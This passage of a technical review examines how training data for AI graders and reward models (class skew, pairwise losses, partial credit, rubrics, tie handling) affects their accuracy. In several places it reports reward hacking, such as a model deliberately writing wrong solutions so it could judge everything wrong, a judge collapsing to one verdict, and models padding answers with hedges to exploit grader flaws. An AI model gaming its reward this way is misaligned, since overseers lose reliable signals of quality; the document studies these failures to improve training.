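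Suppose the grader gives the sound step 0.85 and the flawed one 0.80. Cross-entropy penalizes the 0.80 heavily, pushing it towards zero. The researchers worry that this also lowers the scores of sound steps that share most of the same reasoning. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap of 0.05, so it widens the gap without requiring either score to reach a particular level.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. The researchers raised the total to roughly 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and labelling them as flawed continuations at an earlier point. In the standard coat solution, "60 × 1.10 = 66" would count as a flawed first step because nobody has yet worked out the 60. Such a step is relevant and well written, so the grader has to check whether the solution so far supports it. But if the order of the steps doesn't matter, a later step can be valid early on, and the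 label is then wrong. A grader trained on these pairs might also learn to reject a concise solution that skips an obvious step.

The researchers started from Qwen-PRM-7B and measured errors on PRMBench:

| Further training | Flawed steps accepted | Sound steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy, with later steps added | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pairwise loss, human-labelled pairs only | 61.1% | 7.1% |
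| PRISM: pairwise loss, later steps added, easy pairs first | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The later steps had little effect under cross-entropy, so most of the benefit depended on combining them with comparisons. In a separate test on identical data, the pairwise loss reduced false acceptances to 61.8%, compared with 67.3% for cross-entropy. False alarms were not reported for that test, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from greater strictness.

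The pairwise loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores. If all the scores drifted down, false acceptances would fall and false alarms would rise, even if the ranking stayed the same. On PRMBench, PRISM had a better balance of the two errors across a range of pass marks, so it evidently learned more than to give lower scores. On ProcessBench, it mostly became stricter. For problems from OlympiadBench, its accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 54.6% to 58.5%, but its accuracy on correct ones fell from 85.5% to 72.6%. The combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. It also fell on the Omni-MATH problems and barely changed on the two easier sets.

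### Is a false acceptance worse than a false alarm?

The PRISM researchers accept more false alarms because they consider false acceptances more harmful. Suppose a model writes many solutions, a grader marks each as pass or fail, and the developer picks one that passed. Let p be the share of solutions that are right and α the share of wrong ones that the grader accepts. If the grader never rejects a right solution, the chance of picking a right one approaches

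p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as the number of solutions grows. With p at 20% and α at 10%, the limit is 71%, and writing more solutions cannot raise it. But if the grader never accepts a wrong solution, the limit is 100% however many right ones it rejects. False alarms then only mean that the model has to write more solutions.

The contrast is less sharp when a grader makes both kinds of error. If it wrongly rejects a share β of right solutions, the paper's own formula for precision gives a limit of

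p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α)

False alarms also lower the limit. In the same example, a grader that also rejects half of the right solutions has a limit of 56%. The limit depends on how much more often the grader accepts right work than wrong work. PRISM's trade-off on PRMBench was worthwhile by this measure, since the original grader accepted sound steps 1.4 times as often as flawed ones and the new grader accepted them 1.9 times as often.

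A similar trade-off applies to graders used in reinforcement learning, where the results were mixed. A small Qwen model reached 42.5% on grade-school problems when trained on PRISM's scores and 31.2% when trained on the original grader's. On five harder problem sets, the PRISM-trained version did better on two and slightly worse on two, and both versions scored zero on the fifth.

### More flawed steps, or more informative solutions?

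The skew is even greater in some data for graders of visual reasoning, such as reading a chart or solving a geometry problem from a diagram. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 565,000 solutions in which only 3.6% of the steps are labeled flawed. To produce the labels, a model continued each solution 16 times from every step, and a step counted as sound if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

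The researchers trained the same grader on different quarters of this collection and tested it on steps that people had labelled. The success rate in the table is the average share of continuations that reached the right answer, and the score is an F1 score averaged over sound and flawed steps:

| Training data | Flawed steps | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 3.6% | 0.86 | 65.1 |
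| A random quarter | 3.6% | 0.86 | 63.4 |
| The quarter with the lowest success rates | 12.6% | 0.60 | 64.2 |
| A quarter favouring solutions with both sound and flawed steps | 11.0% | 0.72 | 64.7 |

Both quarters with more flawed steps beat the random one, but the quarter with the most flawed steps did not do best. Li and colleagues attribute this to some of its steps being wrongly labeled sound. If only one of 16 continuations from a step succeeds, the step may well be wrong, and the model may have corrected the error or guessed the answer. Choosing solutions with low success rates brings in many such steps.

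Marking more steps as flawed is not enough to fix these labels. When a step needed at least two successful continuations to count as sound, instead of one, the score on the full collection fell from 65.1 to 64.3. Requiring three lowered it to 63.0. The stricter rule mislabels some correct steps in hard problems, because few continuations from those steps succeed.

Li and colleagues instead scored each solution by

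(s(1 − s) + 0.05) × R

where s is the share of its steps labelled sound and R is the average success rate of those sound steps. The product s(1 − s) is highest when half the steps are sound. The 0.05 gives some weight to solutions whose steps are all sound or all flawed. Suppose a solution has four sound steps and two flawed ones, and the sound ones lead to the right answer half the time. Its score is (0.22 + 0.05) × 0.5, or about 0.14. A solution with only sound steps scores at most 0.05, even if every continuation succeeds.

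A grader reached 65.5 whether it was trained on the highest-scoring quarter of the data or the highest-scoring tenth. Choosing by R alone gave 62.8, below the random quarter, because solutions with very reliable labels often contain no mistakes. These differences are modest, and a one-point gap between two selections could be chance, since random subsets containing between 5% and 50% of the data scored from 62.9 to 64.0. But for a second model, the highest-scoring 5% gave 64.4 and a random 5% gave 53.5, a gap much less likely to be chance.

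The researchers attribute the value of mixed solutions to a larger training signal. In their simplified model, a grader learns most from steps that an ideal grader would be unsure about, and a mixture of labels suggests that a solution contains such steps. Mixed solutions may also help for a simpler reason, which is that sound and flawed steps from one solution share a problem and a writing style, so a grader can't tell them apart by topic or phrasing. PRISM's pairs have the same advantage.

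In biology, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, also found that a selected subset can do about as well as the full dataset, in this case 100,000 solutions out of 351,000. They balanced their data by how reliable the labels seemed, not by the share of flawed steps.

### When a judge is rewarded for its verdict

A slight imbalance between sound and flawed steps can do much more damage when a judge is trained by reinforcement learning. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to reason about each step of a mathematics solution and then call it right or wrong, with a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. The researchers normally discarded surplus sound steps until the two labels were equally common. When they skipped this in one experiment, 56.5% of the steps were labelled sound, and the judge's average score on ProcessBench fell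 from 60.5 to 47.9.

Xiong and colleagues report that the judge increasingly called every step sound, until training broke down. The reward helps to explain why such a small skew mattered. If the judge cannot tell whether a step is sound, answering "sound" earns the reward 56.5% of the time and "flawed" 43.5%, so it does best by always answering "sound". A grader trained with cross-entropy would give the same step a probability of 0.565, and a developer could later move the pass mark, which isn't possible with a written verdict because it has no score.

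The training method can then make the habit permanent. The judge wrote four verdicts on each step, and training compared their rewards, so four identical verdicts gave the judge nothing to learn from. The researchers saw this happen even with balanced data and changed a training setting to keep the verdicts varied.

Skew can also run the other way, since a weak model gets most hard problems wrong. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to judge its own solutions, most of which were wrong. They compared three ways of choosing solutions for it to judge:

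| Solutions used to train judgment | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 74.9% |
| A random sample, with larger rewards for the rarer label | 77.4% |
| One right and one wrong solution to each problem | 78.6% |

The test had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score 50%. The larger rewards for the rarer label remove the incentive to guess the common one. If 25% of solutions are right, recognising a right one earns 0.35/0.25, or 1.4, while recognising a wrong one earns 0.35/0.75, or about 0.47. Always answering "right" and always answering "wrong" then both earn 0.35 on average.

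Choosing one right and one wrong solution for each problem did slightly better still, by 1.2 points. But it also dropped problems that the model always or never solved, and it ensured that a problem's difficulty did not help predict the verdict. Those changes, rather than the balance, could account for the gain.

Yang and colleagues also used unequal rewards to make the judge stricter. The reward was 0.8 for recognising a wrong solution and 0.6 for recognising a right one. To maximise this reward, a judge should reject a solution when the estimated chance of an error exceeds 43%, instead of the 50% threshold under equal rewards. As expected, the judge accepted fewer right solutions, but a larger share of the solutions it accepted were right. Reversing the two rewards had the opposite effect.

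In another experiment, the researchers trained the model only to judge solutions, which it still wrote itself. It appeared to find a shortcut, writing wrong solutions on purpose and then judging everything wrong. Using a fixed set of solutions prevented this, and so did also rewarding the model for solving problems. Setting the right share of flawed examples at the start is therefore not always enough, because a model that writes its own examples can change that share.

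### Choosing a remedy

Developers have several ways to deal with skew:

| Remedy | Can it improve the ranking? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Sometimes | Throws away common examples or repeats rare ones |
| Class weights | Sometimes | Magnifies any wrong labels on rare examples |
| Pairwise loss | Yes | Needs matched pairs and sets no pass mark |
| Moving the pass mark | No | Needs labelled work from the intended use |

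Class weights and resampling change a grader's odds in the same way. Suppose work of a certain kind is flawed with probability f, and a developer multiplies the loss on flawed examples by w. The grader then minimises cross-entropy by giving odds of w × f/(1 − f) that the work is flawed, which is w times the true odds. Showing it each flawed example w times gives the same result. With unlimited data and a flexible enough grader, either method would only undo or reverse the base-rate correction and would not change the ranking.

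Real training sets are limited, so extra weight on rare examples can help a grader learn features it would otherwise neglect. The gain may be small, though. *Athena* repeated solutions containing errors 2, 5 or 10 times in a training set where 21% of the steps were flawed. When the grader chose the best of eight answers to visual mathematics problems, accuracy was 75.2%, 75.2% and 74.9% respectively, compared with 74.8% without repetition. Choosing the best answer depends mainly on how the grader ranks the answers, so a method that mostly shifts the scores should have little effect on accuracy.

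Xiong and colleagues lost little by discarding sound examples, since they only had to remove about a quarter of them. Balancing He and colleagues' real data the same way would have meant discarding more than 99% of the correct functions, which their results suggest would be a serious loss. With data that skewed, it makes more sense to train on balanced examples first and add the full range of sound examples later.

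Training can also give less weight to examples that are already easy for the grader. He et al. did this with focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the grader assigns to the correct label. When p is 0.9, the example counts for only 1% of its usual loss. Most of the easy examples are sound, so this reduces their influence on training. But replacing focal loss with ordinary cross-entropy only lowered precision on variable misuse from 64.8% to 64.2% and recall from 13.7% to 12.8%.

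In reinforcement learning, extra rewards for rare labels serve the same purpose as class weights in cross-entropy. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trained a grader on answers in which 86.9% of the sentences were correct. The grader improved when the researchers added a reward for spotting an incorrect sentence and a penalty for missing one.

A balanced training set builds in the assumption that half of all work is flawed, so the developer needs to choose the pass mark carefully whichever training method they use. This requires no retraining, only a sample of natural work with a realistic share of errors. The developer can accept lower recall to avoid false alarms that waste an expert's time, though more false alarms may be worth checking when a missed error would be serious.

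### How to recognise skew

Developers should report a grader's accuracy on sound and flawed work separately, because a single figure can completely hide a bias toward either verdict. On steps with PRM800K's proportions, a grader that labels every step "sound" is right 73.1% of the time. A grader that has learned to favor that label does well on sound work and badly on flawed work, as Qwen-PRM-7B does. A grader biased toward finding errors shows the reverse pattern, as GenPRM-7B does, although GenPRM-7B's training data may not be the cause.

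Adding flawed examples doesn't always make a grader harsher. Zhao and colleagues found that adding contentless answers didn't. Those answers were easy to tell from real work, so the judge could learn to reject them without becoming harsher on other answers. The risk of harsher grading is greater when the added examples closely resemble sound ones.

To tell whether the pass mark is badly placed or the grader ranks work poorly, a developer can plot how much flawed work the grader passes and how much sound work it flags at each mark. If both are acceptable at some mark, the grader needs no further training. If every mark that catches enough errors also flags too much sound work, the grader needs better training examples. It also helps to check unusual sound work, such as the tax-first coat solution, separately, because a stricter mark affects it first and a test set of mostly standard solutions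 would barely show the change.

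## What do mediocre and excellent examples add?

A grader trained only on pairs that contrast a sound answer with a flawed one can learn to tell them apart and still be unable to rank two sound answers. This hardly matters if it only has to reject bad work. But if the grader is used to train a model, the answers get better as the model improves, and the grader eventually has to tell good answers from excellent ones. Earlier in training, it may have to choose between two flawed answers, one of which is nearly right.

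### Five answers and one training pair

Suppose five answers to the coat problem improve in steps. The table shows the scores that three possible graders would give them:

| Answer | Grader that checks the price | Grader that looks for working | Grader that judges overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "$20", no working | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. The near miss: $68, with working | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3. "$66", no working | 5 | 0 | 3 |
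| 4. The standard solution | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 5. The standard solution, plus why the tax applies to the reduced price | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If every training pair contrasts answer 1 with answer 5, all three graders have a margin of 5 and a pairwise loss of 0.007, so training does not favor the third. Yet the price checker cannot rank the last three answers, and the second grader ranks the near miss above a correct answer. A pair made of answers 2 and 3 would reveal the second grader's error, since its loss on that pair is 5. On a pair made of answers 4 and 5, both of the simpler graders would have a loss of 0.69, compared with 0.31 for the third.

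The price checker also becomes less useful as training goes on. At first, the model's attempts may include all five answers. Once the model writes only answers 4 and 5, the checker gives every attempt the same score, which provides no training signal.

*ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions using a grader that scored answers against lists of criteria, and tied scores began to increase during training. Groups of answers with identical scores rose from 2.8% in the first pass through the data to 7.7% in the third. In 65% of these ties at first, and 85% later, every answer got full marks. A judge that compared the tied answers directly separated answers in only 90 of 847 groups. Answers in the other groups may have been equally good, or too close for the judge to rank consistently.

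### Steps that are correct but do not help

The step "10% of 80 is 8" is true, but it does not help solve the coat problem, because the tax applies to $60. With only two labels, a developer has to call this step sound or flawed. PRM800K has a third, neutral label, which Lightman and colleagues used for ambiguous steps. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) take it to mean that a step is "correct but suboptimal".

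Their process reward model, PathFinder-PRM, judges errors and usefulness separately. It first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error and whether it conflicts with the question or earlier steps. It then reads the step again, along with those two predictions, and estimates the probability that the step is both free of errors and useful. A neutral step therefore passes both error checks but fails the final one. For steps that people had marked wrong, a language model labeled which checks each step failed, and the researchers discarded any step that the model passed on all three.

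They also trained two simpler versions. One predicted a single error label before the final judgment, and the other made only the final judgment:

| Grader | ProcessBench | PRMBench, overall | PRMBench, redundant or circular steps | Solving problems by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathFinder-PRM | 69.5 | 67.7 | 58.9 | 48.3 |
| Single error label | 67.0 | 67.3 | 56.9 | 45.4 |
| Final judgment only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 45.5 |

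Separating the judgments helped overall, but the version with only a final judgment was better at spotting redundant and circular steps, the clearest cases of steps that don't help. PathFinder-PRM's advantage came mainly from finding real errors. All three versions treated neutral steps as failing the final judgment, so the comparison doesn't show what the neutral examples contributed.

The search results are less impressive than the averages make them look. In the search, a grader picked the best of eight candidate steps at each point. Most of PathFinder-PRM's lead over the final-judgment version came from solving three more problems on each of two small competition sets. Its average of 48.3 was barely above the 48.0 from majority voting over eight solutions.

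### Credit for partial success

A whole solution can also deserve partial credit, as when DeepSeekMath-V2 gives half marks to proofs with minor errors. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) graded proofs on the 0–7 scale used in mathematics competitions. When its grader chose the best of 16 proofs, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a simple pass-or-fail grader and 4.62 for human experts. Few model-written proofs in the paper's collection were complete, so a pass-or-fail grader would often have to choose among proofs it had failed.

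Ma and colleagues prompted existing models rather than training one, and their grader also used reference solutions, a marking scheme and the combined results of several runs. The finer scale may therefore explain only part of the gap. Grades on the scale were not very accurate without criteria. OpenAI's o3 model was off by 1.68 points on average with only general instructions, and by 0.96 when it also had a reference solution and a marking scheme.

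Partial credit can also distinguish a missing fact from a false one. In *ConRub-Med*, one version of the grader gave credit for each criterion that an answer met, while another also deducted credit for incorrect content. Models trained without deductions earned higher rewards but averaged 49.3 on medical tests, compared with 51.5 for models trained with deductions. They also wrote longer answers, which suggests that they had learned to mention as much as possible because errors were not penalized.

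Developers often have to make partly successful examples themselves. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (2026) found no variation in quality within the groups of examples in existing datasets, so it used templates to create progressively worse versions of explanations. Partly successful examples are also scarce in robotics, because most public recordings show robots succeeding.

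Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained graders to watch a video of a robot and score its progress on a task from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). They made failures out of successful recordings in two ways:

- They kept the video and changed the task. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video shows partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and none at cleaning the pot.
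- They kept the task and cut the video short, so that it ended with the task partly done.

A model then checked each new example against the scoring rules. Relabelled examples, like Wang, Kulikov and colleagues' answers to altered questions, are competent work that does not do what the user asked.

The training set also included recordings from RoboArena, a collection of natural successes and failures on a single type of robot, with scores from people. The table shows how far the scores of a 4-billion-parameter grader were from the correct ones, on average:

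| Training data | Error on all test sets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| RoboArena and successful recordings of other robots | 1.45 | 0.80 |
| The same, plus relabelled tasks | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus relabelled tasks and shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

When trained without the added failures, the grader did as well on RoboArena as with the full mix, but much worse on the other robots and worse overall than the untrained model. Every other robot in its training data had earned a 5, so it may have learned to give high scores to any robot that did not look like RoboArena's. Adding relabelled tasks reversed most of this decline, but the grader only did better than the untrained model once the researchers had also added the shortened videos.

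People had checked the test failures for the other robots, but those failures came from the same two methods, so the table doesn't show that the added examples help with natural failures on unfamiliar robots. On RoboArena, where the failures are natural, the added examples made no difference.

A test on a real robot arm is more encouraging. The researchers used scores from a larger, 8-billion-parameter grader, trained on the full mix, to improve the arm's performance on two unfamiliar tasks. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. When a person gave the rewards instead, it reached 75% and 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the researchers did not repeat the test with a grader trained without the added failures.

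In simulation, the researchers also compared graders that scored progress with one that judged only success or failure. Robots learned faster from the progress scores. But they learned about equally well from perfectly accurate success-or-failure rewards, so they do not seem to need partial credit itself. The researchers suggest that graders learn to judge progress more easily than success or failure.

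### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the scores a grader gives while the true quality of the answers falls. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that it comes mainly from the grader's errors in scoring the answers it ranks highest.

Their argument starts from a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal result, an answer with score u becomes more likely in proportion to e^(u/β), where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose that scores and true quality are both spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the original model's answers, and let q(u) be the true quality of an answer with score u. The trained model's average quality is then

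∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du, with both integrals running from 0 to 1

If β is 0.1, 63% of the trained model's output comes from the top-scoring tenth of the original answers. Reversing the grader's ranking within that tenth does about 8,100 times as much damage as reversing it within the bottom tenth.

Even then, average quality falls only from 0.90 to 0.89, and a weaker penalty could never make the loss larger than 0.1. But if the grader reverses the order of the whole top half, strong enough training brings average quality back towards 0.5, where it started. By this formula, confusing excellent answers with very good ones limits progress, but severe over-optimisation happens only if mediocre or bad answers get top scores.

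Zhang and colleagues refine rubrics, lists of weighted yes-or-no criteria, to rank the best answers more accurately. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each question, and an answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. GPT-4.1 then compares two strong answers and adds or changes criteria to capture the difference. In the iterative version, it repeats this with the two answers that score highest on the latest rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring the answer to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

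The researchers compared pairs by a "good" model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with pairs by a "great" one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The middle columns show how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better. The last shows how often a small Qwen model trained on the rubrics beat a stronger model on health questions:

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Strong answers ranked correctly | Weak answers ranked correctly | Wins on health questions |
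|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| One good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| One great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Four great pairs from varied models | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between one good pair and one great pair, because both involve the same number of refinements. Great answers improved the ranking of strong answers more than good answers did, but improved the ranking of weak answers less. Great answers also raised the win rate by three to four points in health, finance and a general set of questions. In longer runs on health and finance, models trained with the original rubrics or a single refinement peaked early then declined, while those trained with four varied pairs kept their gains for much longer.

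The researchers counted ties as wrong, so accuracies below 50% do not mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing. Some of the improvement may come from fewer ties. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the trained model may have learned to produce responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly. But scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, also rose, from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the four varied pairs.

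Excellent answers did not help in the same way when used to train an ordinary reward model. Adding 5,000 answers from stronger models to 5,000 from the model being trained did not make the reward model better at guiding that model's training. The researchers worry that a reward model learns superficial features of the stronger models' answers, which a rubric leaves out. They note that other teams have succeeded with far larger collections.

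### Why pair the best with the worst?

An earlier method did almost the opposite of contrasting strong answers. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, had a language model write 64 answers to each question, used an existing grader to find the best and the worst, and trained a new grader on these pairs together with human comparisons. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts. The last column gives the win rate of the new grader's favourite among 64 summaries against a single ordinary one:

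| Training data | Agreement with people | Win rate of its favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random answers, ranked by the existing grader | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best answer and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best answer and the worst one | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Wide gaps worked best here because the existing grader supplied the labels. It often misjudges two similar answers but rarely ranks the worst of 64 above the best. Pace and colleagues prove that if the grader's estimate of the probability that one answer beats another is never off by more than ε, the label is right with probability at least 1 − 2ε, given enough samples. The proof assumes that at least one pair contains an answer that is unmistakably better than the other, which would not be true of two sound solutions to the coat problem.

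These results are compatible with *Chasing the Tail*. A grader that labels its own training data should stick to pairs it can judge reliably, while a stronger model or a person can label closer pairs. Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs may still be useful if people label them. Unlike in the coat example, their grader did not learn from extremes alone, since half of its training data was human comparisons.

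### An accurate grader can teach slowly

A grader that ranks every answer correctly may still work poorly for training if its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this closeness by the variance of the scores that a grader gives to the current model's answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the average variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold.

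Multiplying every score by the same number would increase the variance without making the grader more informative, so the researchers put all their graders on the same scale. The important difference between graders is then how much of that scale each one uses for answers the current model is likely to write. A grader could give very different scores to an empty answer and a perfect proof, yet score all the model's attempts between 0.70 and 0.71.

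To test this, they used a high-quality reward model as the true standard and made a copy that ranked answers identically but with smaller gaps between scores. A small language model improved much more slowly with this perfectly accurate copy than with less accurate graders whose scores varied more. In the first few passes through the data, some inaccurate graders worked better than the true standard. This advantage did not last, because true quality levelled off sooner with the inaccurate graders and could fall as the model learned to exploit their mistakes.

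The best grader also differed between language models, because variance depends on the model as well as the grader. The grader with the widest spread of scores was not the best for any model. Its scores rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for quality to rise as much.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that differences in score help only between answers of different quality. For example, a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019 has several correct answers. A widely used reward model gave these scores from −1.3 down to −19.3, and gave one wrong answer −18.8, higher than the lowest correct one. On a larger test, the model ranked good answers above bad ones 99.2% of the time but gave nearly equal scores to equally good answers only 42.4% of the time.

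A model can learn to exploit such differences. Viswanathan and colleagues trained a grader on a set in which 20% of the pairs contained two equally correct answers, with the more hesitant one labelled as better. A model trained on the grader's scores filled its answers with "possibly" and became less accurate. Including a pair of excellent answers with a forced winner can therefore do more harm than leaving it out.

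As a remedy, the researchers estimated how uncertain each score was and gave the same reward to answers whose scores were probably equivalent. This clearly improved the trained model in 10 of 24 comparisons. They found no significant losses, though one run failed so badly that the average for its grader fell from 51.6 to 33.4 on a mathematics test.

Another remedy is to label ties as ties. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains graders of generated video, adds pairs of good samples with this label to discourage isolated peaks in the scores. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, offer a loss that covers ties as well as degrees of preference, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Let s be the difference between two answers' scores. The grader learns thresholds that divide the possible values of s into one range for each label. If the thresholds around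 "about equal" are −1 and 1, the probability of that label is

σ(1 − s) − σ(−1 − s)

The predicted probability of a tie is 46% when the scores are equal and 10% when they differ by three points. For a pair labelled as a tie, the loss therefore rises from 0.77 to 2.29 as the scores move apart. The usual pairwise loss cannot represent a tie, and it always falls as the preferred response's lead grows. Earlier methods used hand-set margins to represent degrees of preference, whereas this grader learns the thresholds from the data.

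### How the useful mix moves

As a model improves, its obvious failures become rare, so the grader needs fewer comparisons between bad and good answers and more between good and excellent ones. Measurements support several parts of this account.

Razin and colleagues measured the benefit of matching the examples to the current model. They trained five graders on different mixtures of pairs, some written by that model and the rest by a variety of others:

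| Share of pairs from the current model | Accuracy on its answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Variance on its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |

Raising the share from 0% to 75% gained seven points on the current model's answers and lost three on the others. Raising it from 75% to 100% gained almost nothing and lost ten more. A developer who expects the model's answers to change would therefore benefit from keeping some outside examples.

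Pace and colleagues measured the effect of renewing the examples. After reinforcement learning, they sampled new answers from the improved model and used them to train the grader again. Over repeated rounds, the grader got better at picking out the model's best answers, but its gains on older human comparisons shrank, so a developer who tested only on those comparisons would have missed the benefit.

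Examples from weaker models also help only up to a point. Pala and colleagues added 50,000 examples, mostly from a weaker model's solutions, to PathFinder-PRM's human-labelled data, and its ProcessBench score rose from 65.2 to 69.5, so the grader evidently learned something from the weaker model's mistakes. With 200,000 such examples, the score was 68.8.

None of these experiments varied the shares of weak, middling and excellent answers during training while holding their number and source fixed. Moving towards stronger examples is therefore a reasonable inference, but the experiments don't show when or how quickly to do it. A developer can still watch for signs that the mix should change, such as more ties at full marks or less variance in the scores of the model's latest answers. If a person or a stronger grader can still find real differences among the tied answers, those answers are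 good candidates for new training pairs.

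## Can a grader be trained without deliberately flawed examples?

A grader trained on labels can hardly do without flawed work of some kind, because it could fit an error-free training set perfectly by always answering "sound". But the training loss doesn't require anyone to make the flaws on purpose. PRM800K, for example, contains only a model's own attempts at problems. CriticGPT's critics did worse without planted bugs, but the raters in that experiment also lost their answer key.

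### Natural errors with automatic labels

The oldest alternative is to sample solutions from a model and label each one by checking its final answer. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a grader this way in 2021, on solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. In 2023, Math-Shepherd extended the method to single steps, labelling each step by whether a model's continuations from it reach the right answer.

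Both methods miss errors that do not change the final answer. An answer check passes the lucky coat solution, which takes 25% of 80 to be 14 but still reaches the correct answer, $66. Sampling continuations may miss the error too. After the line "80 − 14 = 66", a solver that adds the tax gets $72.60, but one that stops there, or notices that a quarter of 80 is 20, gets $66. If a step counts as sound when at least one of eight attempts succeeds, the false step will probably pass.

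*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) gives an idea of how often solutions with the right answer contain an error. Claude Opus 5.5 was given reference solutions and looked for the first error in mathematics solutions by four other models. Among solutions with the right answer, it found an error in about 16% of Llama's, 14% of Mistral's and 5% of Qwen's and Phi-4's. The ProcessBench annotators found that the share can be much higher on harder problems.

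Duan and colleagues list ProcessBench scores for several graders built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. All of them learned from natural errors, but the labels came from different sources:

| Source of the step labels | Grade-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| People (PRM800K) | 68.3 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Continuations, kept only where a language model agreed | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
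| A language model, on examples chosen for uncertainty | 81.6 | 67.0 | 75.0 |

The training sets for the first and third rows both started as 860,000 solutions labelled by continuations. For the third, a language model also labelled the solutions, and the researchers dropped the 40% on which the two methods disagreed. The low score in the first row therefore seems to come from bad labels, not from using natural errors. Lee and colleagues got a similar result with a grader trained on labels from continuations. It averaged 27.7 and gave sound and flawed steps almost the same scores.

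Final-answer labels can work better than this, though they too do worse on hard problems. A reward model in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), trained on them alone, scored 68.9 on ProcessBench's grade-school problems and 28.3 on Omni-MATH. How much that matters depends on the grader's job. Gan and colleagues trained versions of their grader on one kind of label at a time:

| Labels | ProcessBench | Choosing the best solution |
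|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0% |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 74.2% |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4% |

Adding step labels to final-answer labels barely helped the grader choose among solutions, but it improved the grader's ability to find the first error by nearly ten points. The final-answer labels were cleaner than a plain answer check would produce, because a language model had already filtered out doubtful cases.

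### When the solver stops making easy mistakes

Sampling supplies flawed work only while the solver makes mistakes. If the solver fails the coat problem once in 1,000 attempts, a developer needs about 100,000 samples to collect 100 flawed solutions. The researchers who used Claude to find errors had this difficulty with Phi-4. They wanted problems that each model solved only some of the time, but Phi-4 was so accurate that only 25 qualified.

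Models make more errors on harder problems, but labeling their solutions takes a long time. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems. Of the 1,860 steps, 42% were wrong or built on an earlier mistake. Most of the problems asked for proofs or other open-ended answers, so the solutions to them couldn't be labeled by checking a final answer. The annotation took more than 500 hours, or more than two and a half hours per solution on average.

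Stronger solvers' errors are also harder to detect. When the same three models acted as graders, all of them most easily caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver. GPT-5 and Gemini both had the most trouble with Gemini's errors. A developer can still collect plenty of mistakes from a weaker model, but graders need the least help catching those.

### Labelling only what the grader is unsure about

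Duan and colleagues' method, ActPRM, reduces the number of natural examples that need labels. Their process reward model has 32 output layers, each of which estimates the probability that a step is sound. A solution needs a label if, for any step up to the first predicted error, the average estimate lies between 5% and 95% or the 32 estimates differ by more than a small threshold. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, then labels the solution by finding its first error.

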